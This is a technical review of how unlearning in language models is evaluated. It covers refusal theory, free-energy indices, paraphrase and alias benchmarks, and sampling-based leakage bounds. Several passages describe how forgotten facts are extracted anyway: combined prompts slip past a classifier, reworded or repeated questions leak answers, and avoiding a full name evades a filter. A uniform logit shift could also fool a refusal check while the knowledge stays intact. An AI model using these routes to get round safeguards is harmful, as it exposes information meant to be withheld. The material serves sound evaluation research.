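In another example (3.3 in the paper), confidence carries no information. Suppose there are ten classes, and the nine known ones are always equally likely. The classifier gives each of them a probability of one-ninth, whether the unseen class has a probability of 0 or 0.99. Any fixed threshold treats these two inputs alike, so it must get one of them wrong. Lemma 3.4 states more generally that for every confidence threshold, there is some distribution of data on which it disagrees with the best rule. The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject", but the ten-class example is enough to prove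 the conclusion. Narasimhan and colleagues add that a threshold on the largest logit can also fail, because the largest logit lacks information about the unfamiliar data too.

### A rule for when to refuse

These results do apply to part of Yang and colleagues' system. If questions about the forgotten material are treated as unfamiliar inputs and all other questions as familiar ones, then under Lemma 3.1 a system should refuse when the question is likely enough to concern forgotten material or the model is too unsure of its answer. Their system has a step of this kind, which replaces a reply with a refusal when the reply's free energy is too high. The system also learns from examples of both kinds of question, much as one of Narasimhan and colleagues' methods learns from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images.

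The lemma compares all possible classifiers and refusal rules while holding the data distributions fixed, so it doesn't provide a method for deleting anything. The only constraint in Narasimhan and colleagues' original problem is a limit on the share of inputs the classifier may refuse. The shape of its output distribution is unconstrained, and only its top label matters when it answers.

A model with all its knowledge intact and a perfect refusal filter would therefore be Bayes-optimal in this sense. Yang and colleagues criticise this approach because the knowledge stays in the model and an attacker may get past the filter. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't address it, since it involves neither attackers nor weights. The result they cite fits filtering at least as well as it fits their own approach.

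The later lemmas also weaken the test of success, because it measures confidence by looking for a marked preference among possible outputs. An unlearned model might be confident of a wrong profession for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, just as the classifier was confident that the aeroplane was a cat. The opposite error is also possible. A model that splits its probability equally among nine ways of saying "civil engineer" has a top probability of only 0.11, but every answer it gives reveals the fact.

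### A stronger argument from the retrained model

There is a better argument for working with the whole distribution. It starts from the goal that Ren and colleagues set, which is to match the outputs of the retrained reference model. Write $p^*$ for the retrained model's distribution over answers and $q$ for the unlearned model's. If we draw answers from $p^*$ and score $q$ by its log loss, the ordinary training loss for language models, the expected score is

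$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

The unlearning procedure cannot change $H(p^*)$, the entropy of the retrained model's answers. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$, so the unique best choice of $q$ is the retrained model's entire distribution.

Narasimhan and colleagues use the same identity elsewhere in their paper, in a lemma about training the classifier (4.2), where they combine it with a standard inequality:

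$$\sum_y \big|p^*(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)}$$

If the divergence at some prompt is 0.005, the sum on the left is at most 0.1, so the total probability of any group of answers differs between the two models by at most 0.05. In unlearning, that group could be all the answers that reveal the fact, in any wording. Nobody has to list the paraphrases, so the difficulty Yang and colleagues raise, of deciding where such a list should end, doesn't arise.

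An objective for a single answer offers nothing similar. In the example of Takashi Nakamura's father, the mechanic, a retrained model might give 0.01 each to "mechanic", "car repairer", "garage owner" and "florist", and 0.96 to everything else. After six steps of gradient ascent, the toy model gave "mechanic" 0.009, close to the right value, but it gave "car repairer" 0.871 and everything else only 0.040. Its expected log loss is 3.20, compared with 0.22 for a perfect match. A distribution over five options has four free numbers, and the probability of "mechanic" is only one of them. Even for that one, the gradient ascent objective isn't optimal at the right value, because its loss keeps improving as the probability falls from 0.01 towards zero.

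For answers of several tokens, the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the next-token divergences, each averaged over the openings that the *retrained* model would write. A loss computed only along the listed answer, like that of Yang and colleagues, covers just one of those openings.

This argument is sound, but it supports distribution-level unlearning that aims for the retrained model's distribution, not unlearning that makes the model as unsure as possible.

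### Estimating a distribution that nobody has

The obvious objection is that a developer usually has no retrained model to match. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, try to get around this for classifiers. They fit two simple statistical models, which they call proxies. One, $\hat p$, describes all the training data, and the other, $\hat p_r$, describes only the data to keep. Neither has to be good enough to replace the neural network. Dine and Furon use the difference between the proxies to correct the network's logits, $\ell_y(x)$:

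$$\log q_\eta(y \mid x) = \ell_y(x) + \eta\,\big[\log \hat p_r(y \mid x) - \log \hat p(y \mid x)\big] - \zeta(x; \eta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction and $\zeta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A label that becomes much less likely when the forget set is left out receives a lower score.

Suppose the network gives "mechanic" a probability of 0.90 and all other answers combined 0.10. The proxy for the full data gives "mechanic" 0.80, and the proxy for the retained data gives it 0.10. With $\eta = 1$, the correction multiplies the probability of "mechanic" by 0.125 and that of the other answers by 4.5. After rescaling, "mechanic" has a probability of 0.20. If a retrained network gives it 0.05, the divergence from the retrained network falls from 1.99 to 0.09, although both proxies are inaccurate.

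Dine and Furon derive an exact expression for the average divergence after the correction. Write $p_r$ for the ideal retrained classifier and $f$ for the original network, and average over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \| q_\eta) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \| f) + Z(\eta) + \eta\,\big[\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \| \hat p_r) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \| \hat p)\big]$$

$Z(\eta)$ is the average of the normalising term, which a developer can estimate without knowing $p_r$. It starts at zero and, in useful cases, falls below zero and then returns to zero as $\eta$ increases. Dine and Furon use a simple search to find the value of $\eta$ where it returns to zero, and treat this as the largest safe value (about 1.5 in the example above). For $\eta$ up to this value, the correction cannot increase the average divergence if the proxy for the retained data is closer to the ideal classifier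 than the proxy for the full data is.

Dine and Furon found that this condition sometimes fails, especially with weak proxies or uninformative features. A developer can test only the part that concerns retained data. If the test fails, Dine and Furon's algorithm sets $\eta$ to zero and leaves the network unchanged.

They prove a second bound that does not need this condition. It depends on the difference between the two proxies' errors, so similar errors largely cancel. They therefore build both proxies from one fit. They label each training example with its class and whether it belongs to the forget set, then model each combination separately. Dropping the combinations for the forget set and rescaling gives the proxy for the retained data.

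The bounds are averages, and Dine and Furon stress that these bounds don't protect individual examples. The average divergence could be small even when the divergence on the one question that matters is large.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Dine and Furon say their propositions cover several existing methods that correct a language model's logits using auxiliary models. One trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the main model's. Their analysis could allow developers to calculate the strength of such a correction instead of tuning it by hand. But their own proxies need a fixed list of classes, which open-ended text doesn't have. With a poor proxy, the guarantee might only support leaving the model unchanged.

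Even a perfect match with a retrained model's outputs would not show that the knowledge was gone. Dine and Furon's correction can be applied without changing the network's weights, and Ren and colleagues classify methods that offset logits as suppression rather than removal. Dine and Furon also give the option of training the corrected behaviour into the weights, but whether training a model to copy a retrained model's outputs also removes the knowledge from its weights is an empirical question.

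### Ignorance and unseen prompts

Another objection is that a retrained model would rarely produce the "relatively uniform and low-probability distribution" that Yang and colleagues want. It would still favour plausible answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and after the words "She mainly writes" it would give most of its probability to "in", because it has learned English grammar. An objective that rewards uniform distributions would penalise it for both.

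The log-loss argument therefore does not support Yang and colleagues' own target. They could reply that, in a product, a refusal is more useful than a plausible guess, even a well-calibrated one. That may well be right for hazardous information, but it is an argument about what users should see, and a system could meet that need by refusing to answer.

The log-loss argument also applies to each prompt separately, so its effect on reworded questions depends on generalisation. To cover those questions directly, a developer would have to train on them and need an estimate of the retrained model's answers to each one.

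### What free energy measures

Yang and colleagues use the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, rather than trying to estimate the retrained model's distribution. The name comes from physics, where the Gibbs distribution gives a state with energy $E$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$ at temperature $T$. The softmax is the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 when each token's energy is minus its logit.

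Yang and colleagues give several reasons for using free energy as an index of knowledge. One large logit is enough to make the sum large and the free energy low, whereas high free energy should mean that the model is choosing words more or less at random. Computing the index also takes only one pass through the model, with no sampling of answers. In their experiments on TOFU, newer unlearning methods tended to finish with higher free energy on the forget set, and also did better at forgetting and retaining.

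If the logits in the toy model of Nakamura's father start out equal to the logarithms of its probabilities, the free energy starts at zero. Over the first three steps of gradient ascent, it rises to 0.39 as "mechanic" loses probability. It then falls to -0.66 by the sixth step because the model has become confident of "car repairer". Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real training. Under many methods, the model's top probability first fell and then rose, and they interpret the rise as the model becoming sure of a new answer.

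The free energy doesn't depend on which token has which logit. Swapping the starting probabilities of "florist" and "car repairer" doesn't change the free energy at any step, and it ends at -0.66 either way. But the total probability of the revealing answers ends at 0.92 in the original example and 0.09 after the swap. Free energy therefore measures something closer to confidence than to knowledge of a particular fact, so a model that has replaced a fact with a confident mistake will have a similar free energy to one that has kept the fact.

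### A shift that leaves every answer unchanged

A more basic problem is that the output distribution does not determine free energy. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of (5, 1, 0) and (0, -4, -5) both give probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, because the second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each logit. But the free energies are about -5.02 and -0.02. By Yang and colleagues' index, the second model has far less knowledge, although it would give exactly the same answers.

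Dine and Furon's notation makes the reason clear. They write a network's logits as

$$\ell(x) = \log f(x) + \gamma(x)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of probabilities and $\gamma(x)$ is a number added to every logit, which can vary with the input. Substituting this into the definition gives a free energy of exactly $-\gamma(x)$. Free energy is therefore the one part of the logits that the softmax discards.

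In principle, then, training could lower every logit equally on forget-set questions, which would raise the free energy but leave every answer as likely as before. The refusal step would work perfectly because it checks the free energy, but anyone who had the weights and skipped that step would get the original answers.

The best reply is that nothing in particular leads gradient descent to shift all the logits equally. The derivative of the free energy with respect to a token's logit is minus that token's probability. Gradient steps that raise the free energy therefore lower the most likely token's logit the most, whether or not that token is in the listed answer. If we start from logits of (5, 1, 0) and raise the free energy to -0.02 by many small gradient steps on the logits themselves, the probabilities end at 38.6%, 33.7% and 27.7%. The uniform shift reaches the same free energy but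 leaves the top token at 97.6%.

Real training adjusts weights rather than logits, which makes the reply less certain. Yang and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. For a loss on a single token position, the first AdamW step in the output layer would lower every logit by about the same amount, which would leave the output probabilities almost unchanged. Updates to earlier layers and training on many positions at once would make the logits change by different amounts, so a pure shift is unlikely. A mixture of shifting and flattening is quite possible, and we could not tell from the free energy alone how much of each had occurred.

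Two features of Yang and colleagues' method restrict the shift but do not rule it out. Typical free energies differ widely between models, so the method sets each threshold from the original model's logits. For forget-set questions, the threshold is the free energy the model would have had at that position if the more likely half of the vocabulary were missing. This fixes how far the free energy must rise but does not require the probabilities to change. A second term keeps the free energy low on retained questions, so the same shift cannot be applied to every input. A shift that varied with the question would satisfy both terms.

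Their measurements provide better evidence. In models they had trained with an earlier unlearning method, free energy closely tracked the top probability, which a uniform shift cannot affect. The two may not stay linked once a model trains on free energy directly, since optimising a proxy often weakens its connection to what it stands for. But the scores for their own method, EUA, suggest that its outputs did change. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a composite forgetting score that draws on output probabilities and generated text rose from 0.16 to 9.48 out of 10. The score is a harmonic mean, so it can be that high only if every component is high, and a pure shift would have left the probabilities unchanged.

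This evidence comes from measuring probabilities, which raises the question of why the loss shouldn't constrain them directly. One simple repair would be to subtract the average logit, $\bar z$, before computing the free energy:

$$E' = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v - \bar z}$$

Both sets of logits above then score -3.02. The repaired version would actually constrain the output distribution, but it reaches its maximum, $-\log V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, only when all tokens are equally likely. Its ideal would therefore still be uniform guessing rather than the retrained model's answers. Yang and colleagues leave fuller theoretical guarantees for the energy index to future work.

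For deciding when to refuse, the freedom to shift the logits could be an advantage, because the discarded number may carry information about how familiar an input is. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this use of free energy on image classifiers, as one of the existing scores they compared with their own methods. Their measure combined penalties for wrong labels and for answering unfamiliar inputs, averaged over different rates of refusal. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, free energy did better than the top probability in all 17 comparisons. With the larger ImageNet collection, it did worse in seven out of eight. At least one other method beat it in all 25 comparisons. Unlike Yang and colleagues' models, those classifiers had not been trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by their free energy, so the results are better evidence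 about the raw score than about Yang and colleagues' refusal step.

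## Tests that ask for the same fact in other words or many times

According to Ren and Sutherland's formula, suppressing an answer to one question will affect a reworded question only to the extent that the model processes the two questions alike. An experimenter can test this without examining the weights by asking for the same fact in different words and comparing the replies. Another test is to ask the same question many times, which shows whether the model still gives the fact among its less likely answers.

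### Thirteen methods on reworded questions

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, a benchmark that covers 13 unlearning methods. Nine of them are gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to answer that it doesn't know, each used alone and with either of two terms that protect the retain set. Of the other four, the task vector method trains the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Another adjusts the output probabilities by comparison with a model overtrained on the forget set, and ULD subtracts the logits of an assistant model. The last leaves the model unchanged and adds a prompt instruction to answer as if it had never known the subject.

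Wang and colleagues ran these methods on Phi (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), using three datasets. The first, TOFU, already includes reworded versions of its questions. For the second, a set of questions about the Harry Potter novels, they had GPT-4 write the rewordings. The third, ZsRE, contains real-world facts, such as that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles. For ZsRE, they replaced the subject's name with an alias ("Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"), reversed the question ("Who is the father of Prince William?"), or asked a question whose answer depends on the forgotten fact.

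The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 on TOFU, with ten authors to forget. All scores are percentages, and lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Model | Probability score, original questions | Probability score, reworded questions | ROUGE-L, original questions | ROUGE-L, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the ten authors | 14.6 | 12.3 | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 | 73.2 | 46.0 |
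| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 47.3 |
| Refusal training with a retain term | 87.1 | 65.4 | 36.6 | 27.8 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 45.4 |
| ULD | 97.8 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 49.7 |

The probability score is an average per token, so it understates how much the models differ. For a 15-token answer, a score of 83.4% means the whole answer has a probability of about 7%, and a score of 14.6% means it has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion.

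The main finding is that these models had forgotten little, however the questions were worded. Every method scores lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, and on the originals most are far from the retrained model. These results don't really support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods forget only the exact wording in the forget set. One likely reason the models forgot so little is that Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to keep general ability at a similar level. All 13 models scored above the retrained one on their composite measure of that ability, so the unlearning may have been too gentle.

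The comparison leaves out the model's scores before unlearning, so we can't tell how far the forgetting spread. We can roughly estimate those scores from methods that barely changed the score on the original questions, but the conclusion depends on which method we use. ULD is one such method, and it scored 64.0% on the reworded questions. If the model started near ULD's scores, gradient ascent lowered the score by about 14 points on the original questions but only 4 on the reworded ones. One version of refusal training also barely changed the score on the original questions, at 95.7%, but it scored 70.6% on the reworded ones. If the model started near those scores, the drops are about 12 and 10 points, which would mean that most of the effect carried over to the reworded questions.

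Individual replies can still differ clearly between a question and its paraphrase. Wang and colleagues give an example about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, another invented author. The original question was which genre he is most known for in his writing, and after unlearning with ULD, the model wrongly answered travelogue. When they asked for which genre of literature he is best recognised, it gave the listed answer, French literature. This is a simple case of paraphrase leakage, but they chose the example, so it doesn't show how often such leaks occur.

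Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of reworded *answers* after the model had unlearned two authors. The highest average score on the original questions was 17.5%, for refusal training. For the methods with both figures, scores were about 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on reworded questions. They read this as continued recall of the facts. But a retrained model scored 15.5% for the reference answers to reworded questions on the same split. If the two scores are comparable, a model that never saw the fact could produce similar numbers, since much of any answer consists of grammar and of names that the question supplies.

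### Where forgetting does carry over

On that smaller split, plain gradient ascent lowered the score on reworded questions to 29.1%, about twice the retrained model's 15.5% but far below the 60.2% in the table. Some suppression seems to have reached questions outside the forget set. With a retain term added, the score was 62.5%. This fits the earlier prediction that training on retained questions can cancel suppression at similar prompts. However, NPO showed no such difference, and the separately tuned learning rates make the comparison uncertain. Wang and colleagues' method, PerMU, matched the retrained model on this split.

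Refusals also carry over to reworded questions. In the table, the refusal-trained model's ROUGE-L score on these questions is below the retrained model's, so its replies had little in common with the correct answers. But its probability score for those answers was still 65.4%, so the training had changed what the model wrote first without making them much less likely.

The results for aliases show even more clearly that a method can generalise without removing knowledge. After gradient ascent, Llama 2 had a probability score of 83.3% when an alias replaced the subject's name, compared with 17.0% for a retrained model. The best of the 13 existing methods was the prompt instruction, at 48.8%, although it reduced general ability more than most of the others. Presumably the model linked the alias to the subject and applied the instruction to it. The instruction did not change the weights, so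 the model still contained all the knowledge.

### What the middle layers contain

Wang and colleagues examined a model's internal states to find out why facts survive unlearning. A language model computes each prediction through a stack of layers, and researchers can turn the internal state at any layer into a provisional ranking of next tokens. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the first key token of the correct answer rose quickly up this ranking in the middle layers, though the exact layer varied with the type of knowledge. Wang and colleagues infer that unlearned models retain the target facts in their middle layers.

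The correct token also ranked high in the final layers, though, as we would expect from a model that still gives the listed answer a high probability. The knowledge is therefore not hidden inside the model and missing from its answers. A high rank in the middle layers followed by a low rank in the final layers would be better evidence of a suppressed memory. The ranking also doesn't explain why gradient ascent failed to remove the fact.

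### The Harry Potter model

In the earlier paper *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich described a model they had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They tested it with 300 questions about the series, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 5. They warned that their tests "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", which had already raised doubts about testing with one kind of question.

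The later probes were not very adversarial. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the weaknesses of unlearning benchmarks, describes two of them. Lynch and colleagues found that the model, trained to forget on sentence completions, accurately answered multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. Shi and colleagues recovered information about the books by slightly modifying the questions.

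A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. A person who can't recall the name of Harry's owl may still pick it from a list of four. The result shows that a model can still recognise an answer it can no longer produce. It is weaker evidence of the books' influence on the model, because the web is full of summaries and fan discussions, and a model retrained without the novels would probably answer many of the same questions correctly.

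UGBench includes a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method. After unlearning with this method, Llama 2 had a ROUGE-L score of 87% on the Harry Potter questions in their original wording and 84% on the reworded questions. A model fine-tuned without those questions scored 44% and 41%, perhaps because Llama 2 had already learned about the books in pre-training. Rewording the questions made little difference in this test because the method had removed so little.

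### Harmless changes that alter the verdict

Thaker and colleagues examined whether benchmark results hold up in ordinary use. They excluded deliberate attacks, incoherent text and access to the weights, and kept their questions in English and on the benchmark's subject. This matters because the field relies on a few benchmarks. Of 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 in one public collection, 82% used separate sets of questions to test forgetting and retention, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

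One test combined two TOFU questions in a single prompt. The first asked for the name of an author born in Astana (Nikolai Abilov), whom the model should have forgotten. The second asked for the name of an author born in Accra (Adwoa Ampomah), whom it should still know. A retrained model failed to name Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to refuse said only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and corrupts them before the model processes them. It left this prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors.

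The reply from ECO is a leak, and the refusal is an unnecessary loss of retained knowledge. Thaker and colleagues measured the loss across the dataset, but not the leak, by scoring answers about retained authors. Those scores fell sharply for ECO and refusal training when a question about a forgotten author came first. The scores for gradient ascent changed less but started lower. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether a user asks one question at a time.

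Their change to WMDP was smaller. They took questions that the model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material to forget. They removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. The original model generally became more accurate, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the forget set, accuracy across all subjects fell by 28% and was close to random. Because the term disrupted answers to unrelated questions, this is evidence of collateral damage rather than leakage, but it suggests that RMU had tied its effect to particular words.

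A third demonstration shows that a perfect score can mean little. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces a reply with a refusal if the question or reply contains the full name of any author in the forget set. The filter caught every question in TOFU's 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% of those in the 10% split, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author. But a conversation that avoids the author's full name would get past the filter.

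Behavioural tests are therefore better at detecting failure than at establishing success. If a model reveals a fact it could not have guessed, the information must be accessible through its outputs. If it doesn't reveal the fact, the knowledge may be gone, or a filter, a refusal habit or an unlucky choice of wording may be hiding it. Nor can a tester tell from a leaked fact alone whether the training missed the knowledge altogether or blocked one route to it and left others open.

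Some methods succeed by exploiting the format of a test. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on a phrase that the testing software adds to each question. For the retained questions, that phrase usually included the word "college". Without the phrase, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance. Thaker and colleagues recommend holding back questions in formats that developers haven't seen.

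The same caution applies to other languages. Thaker and colleagues say that translation can affect the results of unlearning tests, but they tested only in English, so their results don't show how often a fact lost in English survives in French. Ren and Sutherland's formula gives no reason to assume that an English test covers both languages.

### Why the most likely answer misleads

Most of these tests use a single reply to each question, usually from greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, object that deployed models usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. Suppose that a model asked about Takashi Nakamura's father now gives "florist" a probability of 0.30, "mechanic" 0.05, and many other jobs at most 0.05 each. Greedy decoding will always return "florist", but with sampling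 about one user in twenty will see the correct answer, "mechanic".

A user can also ask again. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of leaking the fact, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Scholten and colleagues report that sampling exposed leaks in all the leading unlearning methods they tested. They also worked out how much a set of sampled answers can prove. Their simplest measure applies when each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't. If $S_n$ of $n$ answers leak, they compute

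$$M_{\mathrm{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S_n + 1,\; n - S_n)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the true chance of a leak is no higher than $M_{\mathrm{bin}}$. If 5 answers out of 100 leak, the bound at 95% confidence is about 10%. If none leak, it is about 3%, which still allows a 45% chance of a leak over the next 20 answers. Bringing the bound down to 0.3% takes about 1,000 answers without a leak.

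Some answers reveal only part of a secret, so a second measure uses a score between 0 and 1. It bounds the chance that an answer scores above any chosen level $x$:

$$M_{\mathrm{gen}}(x) = 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score $x$ or less. The bound holds for every level at once, but it is looser than a bound for a single level. If none of 100 sampled answers scores above the chosen level, the upper bound on the probability of such an answer is still about 12% at 95% confidence.

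Two further measures bound the mean and the standard deviation of the leakage scores. Scholten and colleagues suggest a simpler score for everyday development, the mean plus twice the standard deviation, which comes without a guarantee. A model that reveals 5% of a secret in every answer would score 0.05. A model that reveals the whole secret in one answer out of twenty has the same mean but would score 0.49. They suggest adjusting the weight on the standard deviation to the application, since it is a judgement about risk.

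Each of these guarantees applies to only one prompt. A thousand safe answers to a question about Nakamura's father do not bound the leak rate when someone words the question differently. Scholten and colleagues also propose a training method that makes outputs less varied, but their measures can be used with any method.

### How leaks grow with repeated sampling

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned repeated sampling into a benchmark score. If $S_j$ is the leakage score of the $j$-th answer to a question, their measure is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

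$$\mathrm{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw $k$ answers and take the highest score, but this estimate varies a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate 200 answers per question and average over every possible choice of $k$ of them. For a score that is either 0 or 1, with $c$ leaks among $n$ answers, the estimate is

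$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 leaks among 200 answers, the estimate for $k = 20$ is 0.66.

The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU. A second language model scored each answer by judging whether it entails the listed answer, meaning that someone who read it would infer that the listed answer is probably true. The table shows results for answers sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities, with no tokens excluded. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another existing method.

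| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the score of the retrained model, which never saw the facts, also rises from 0.169 to 0.622, because a model can guess many professions, genres and languages in 128 attempts. The evidence of remaining knowledge is therefore how far a method scores above the retrained model, which at 128 answers is 0.21 for gradient difference and 0.12 for NPO. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model throughout the table, so their rising scores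 alone are not evidence that they retain the facts.

With one sampled answer, NPO removed about 69% of the difference in score between the original and retrained models. With 128 answers, it removed about 53%. Repeated sampling therefore makes NPO look worse, but by less than one might infer from the jump from 0.206 to 0.745.

The same issue arises with the example from MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and books. The question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model wrote something irrelevant, but one of its 64 sampled answers contained the right number, as did one of the retrained model's. A question about an invented author born in Tel Aviv is more informative, because a model is much less likely to guess a full name than a number close to 666. Even in the most revealing of 128 answers, the retrained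 model gave the wrong name, Amos Golan. The NPO model also gave that name under restricted sampling, but it gave the correct one, Moshe Ben-David, when all tokens were available.

The table also shows that leak rates vary widely between questions. LoUK leaks in 4.9% of single answers. If every question had that rate, the score would be 0.998 at 128 answers, but it is only 0.602. Some questions must leak often while others leak rarely or never. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curves with the formula

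$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_k$ is the score at $k$ answers. Equal leak rates would give $1-(1-L_1)^k$, which rises much faster. The calculation of 64% over 20 answers is correct for one question with a 5% leak rate, but it would overstate the average for a benchmark whose questions merely average 5%.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. A temperature above zero introduces randomness, and higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. Top-$p$ sampling considers only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches $p$. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that $p$ had more influence on leakage than temperature did. On TOFU, sampling more answers barely raised the scores when $p$ was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. This makes sense because, at $p = 0.2$, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least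 0.2, so the model behaves much as it does under greedy decoding.

An analysis of individual tokens suggests how a rare leak can reveal a whole answer. In one example, greedy decoding consistently avoided the first token of a sensitive answer, but once sampling had selected that token, the model assigned high probability to the rest. Unlearning had lowered the probability of starting the answer but left the continuation intact. The analysis does not explain why training affected the first token more than the later ones.

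RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers to the listed questions and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. Its near-zero scores show that a method can suppress many wordings of an answer, at least for those questions. But RULE can select the answers to suppress with the same automatic score that the benchmark uses, which may make its results look better than they would under another measure. It also scores far below the retrained model, so by that standard it suppresses the answers too much.

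### When the scores disagree

Whether a reply counts as a leak can depend on which automatic measure is used. ROUGE-L gave a low score to "She mainly writes in English", which contained the fact, but it can also give a high score to a wrong answer. If the listed answer is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, a reply that calls him a florist scores well because it repeats most of the sentence. Comparing numerical representations of the two sentences can also give a high score, because their subject is the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues found wrong answers that scored high on both measures, while the entailment model and a language-model judge correctly gave them zero.

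No single score suits every benchmark. The answers in MUSE are often just a name or number, so the score used there was how much of the answer appeared in the reply. The entailment score was less useful for MUSE because it gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

The entailment results on TOFU also warrant some caution. Even before unlearning, the model scored only 0.288 on one sampled answer, despite being trained on these exact facts. Either a 1-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes when sampling freely, or the judge misses correct answers. It is reassuring that GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, produced a similar pattern across methods and settings, but two models can make the same mistakes.

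On WMDP, the result depends on the question format. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model chose the correct option 26% of the time after NPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and more samples didn't change this. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it in over 90% of cases. Without any options, it wrote gibberish, which a judge that checks only for leaks would give a perfect score. Scoring only the chosen letter can miss leaks, because a model may pick the wrong letter but reveal the hazardous information in its explanation.

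Human readers could settle some of these disputes, but little of this evidence comes from them. Wang and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. The agreement between Reisizadeh and colleagues' two judges shows that the automatic scores are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show how often a person would agree with them.

### How many questions a fair test needs

Even a perfect judge can assess only the answers to questions that the experimenter asks. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the forgotten material MUSE's questions cover. They used software to convert the text into a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two entities and a relation, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts). They estimate that MUSE's 100 test questions cover 0.8% of the knowledge in its news articles and 7.1% of the knowledge in its books.

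The LUCID system first removes facts that also appear in the retain set, since unlearning should leave those intact. It then uses a language model to write questions about each remaining fact.

| Corpus | Facts in the forget set | Facts left after removing overlap | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. Counting them as leaks would penalise a model for keeping knowledge it was supposed to keep. In one comparison, including the shared facts raised the average ROUGE score from 19.7% to 26.1% and the entailment score from 32.4% to 35.2%. LUCID treats two facts as the same only if the entities and the relation match exactly, so it will miss some shared facts that the texts express differently.

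Jiang and colleagues say that LUCID found about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge as earlier tests. But LUCID also has roughly 700 times as many questions for the news articles and 1,100 times as many for the books, so we would expect an increase of about that size even if the rate of leakage had stayed the same. The larger test identifies many more individual failures, but it doesn't necessarily show that the models leaked more often than earlier tests suggested.

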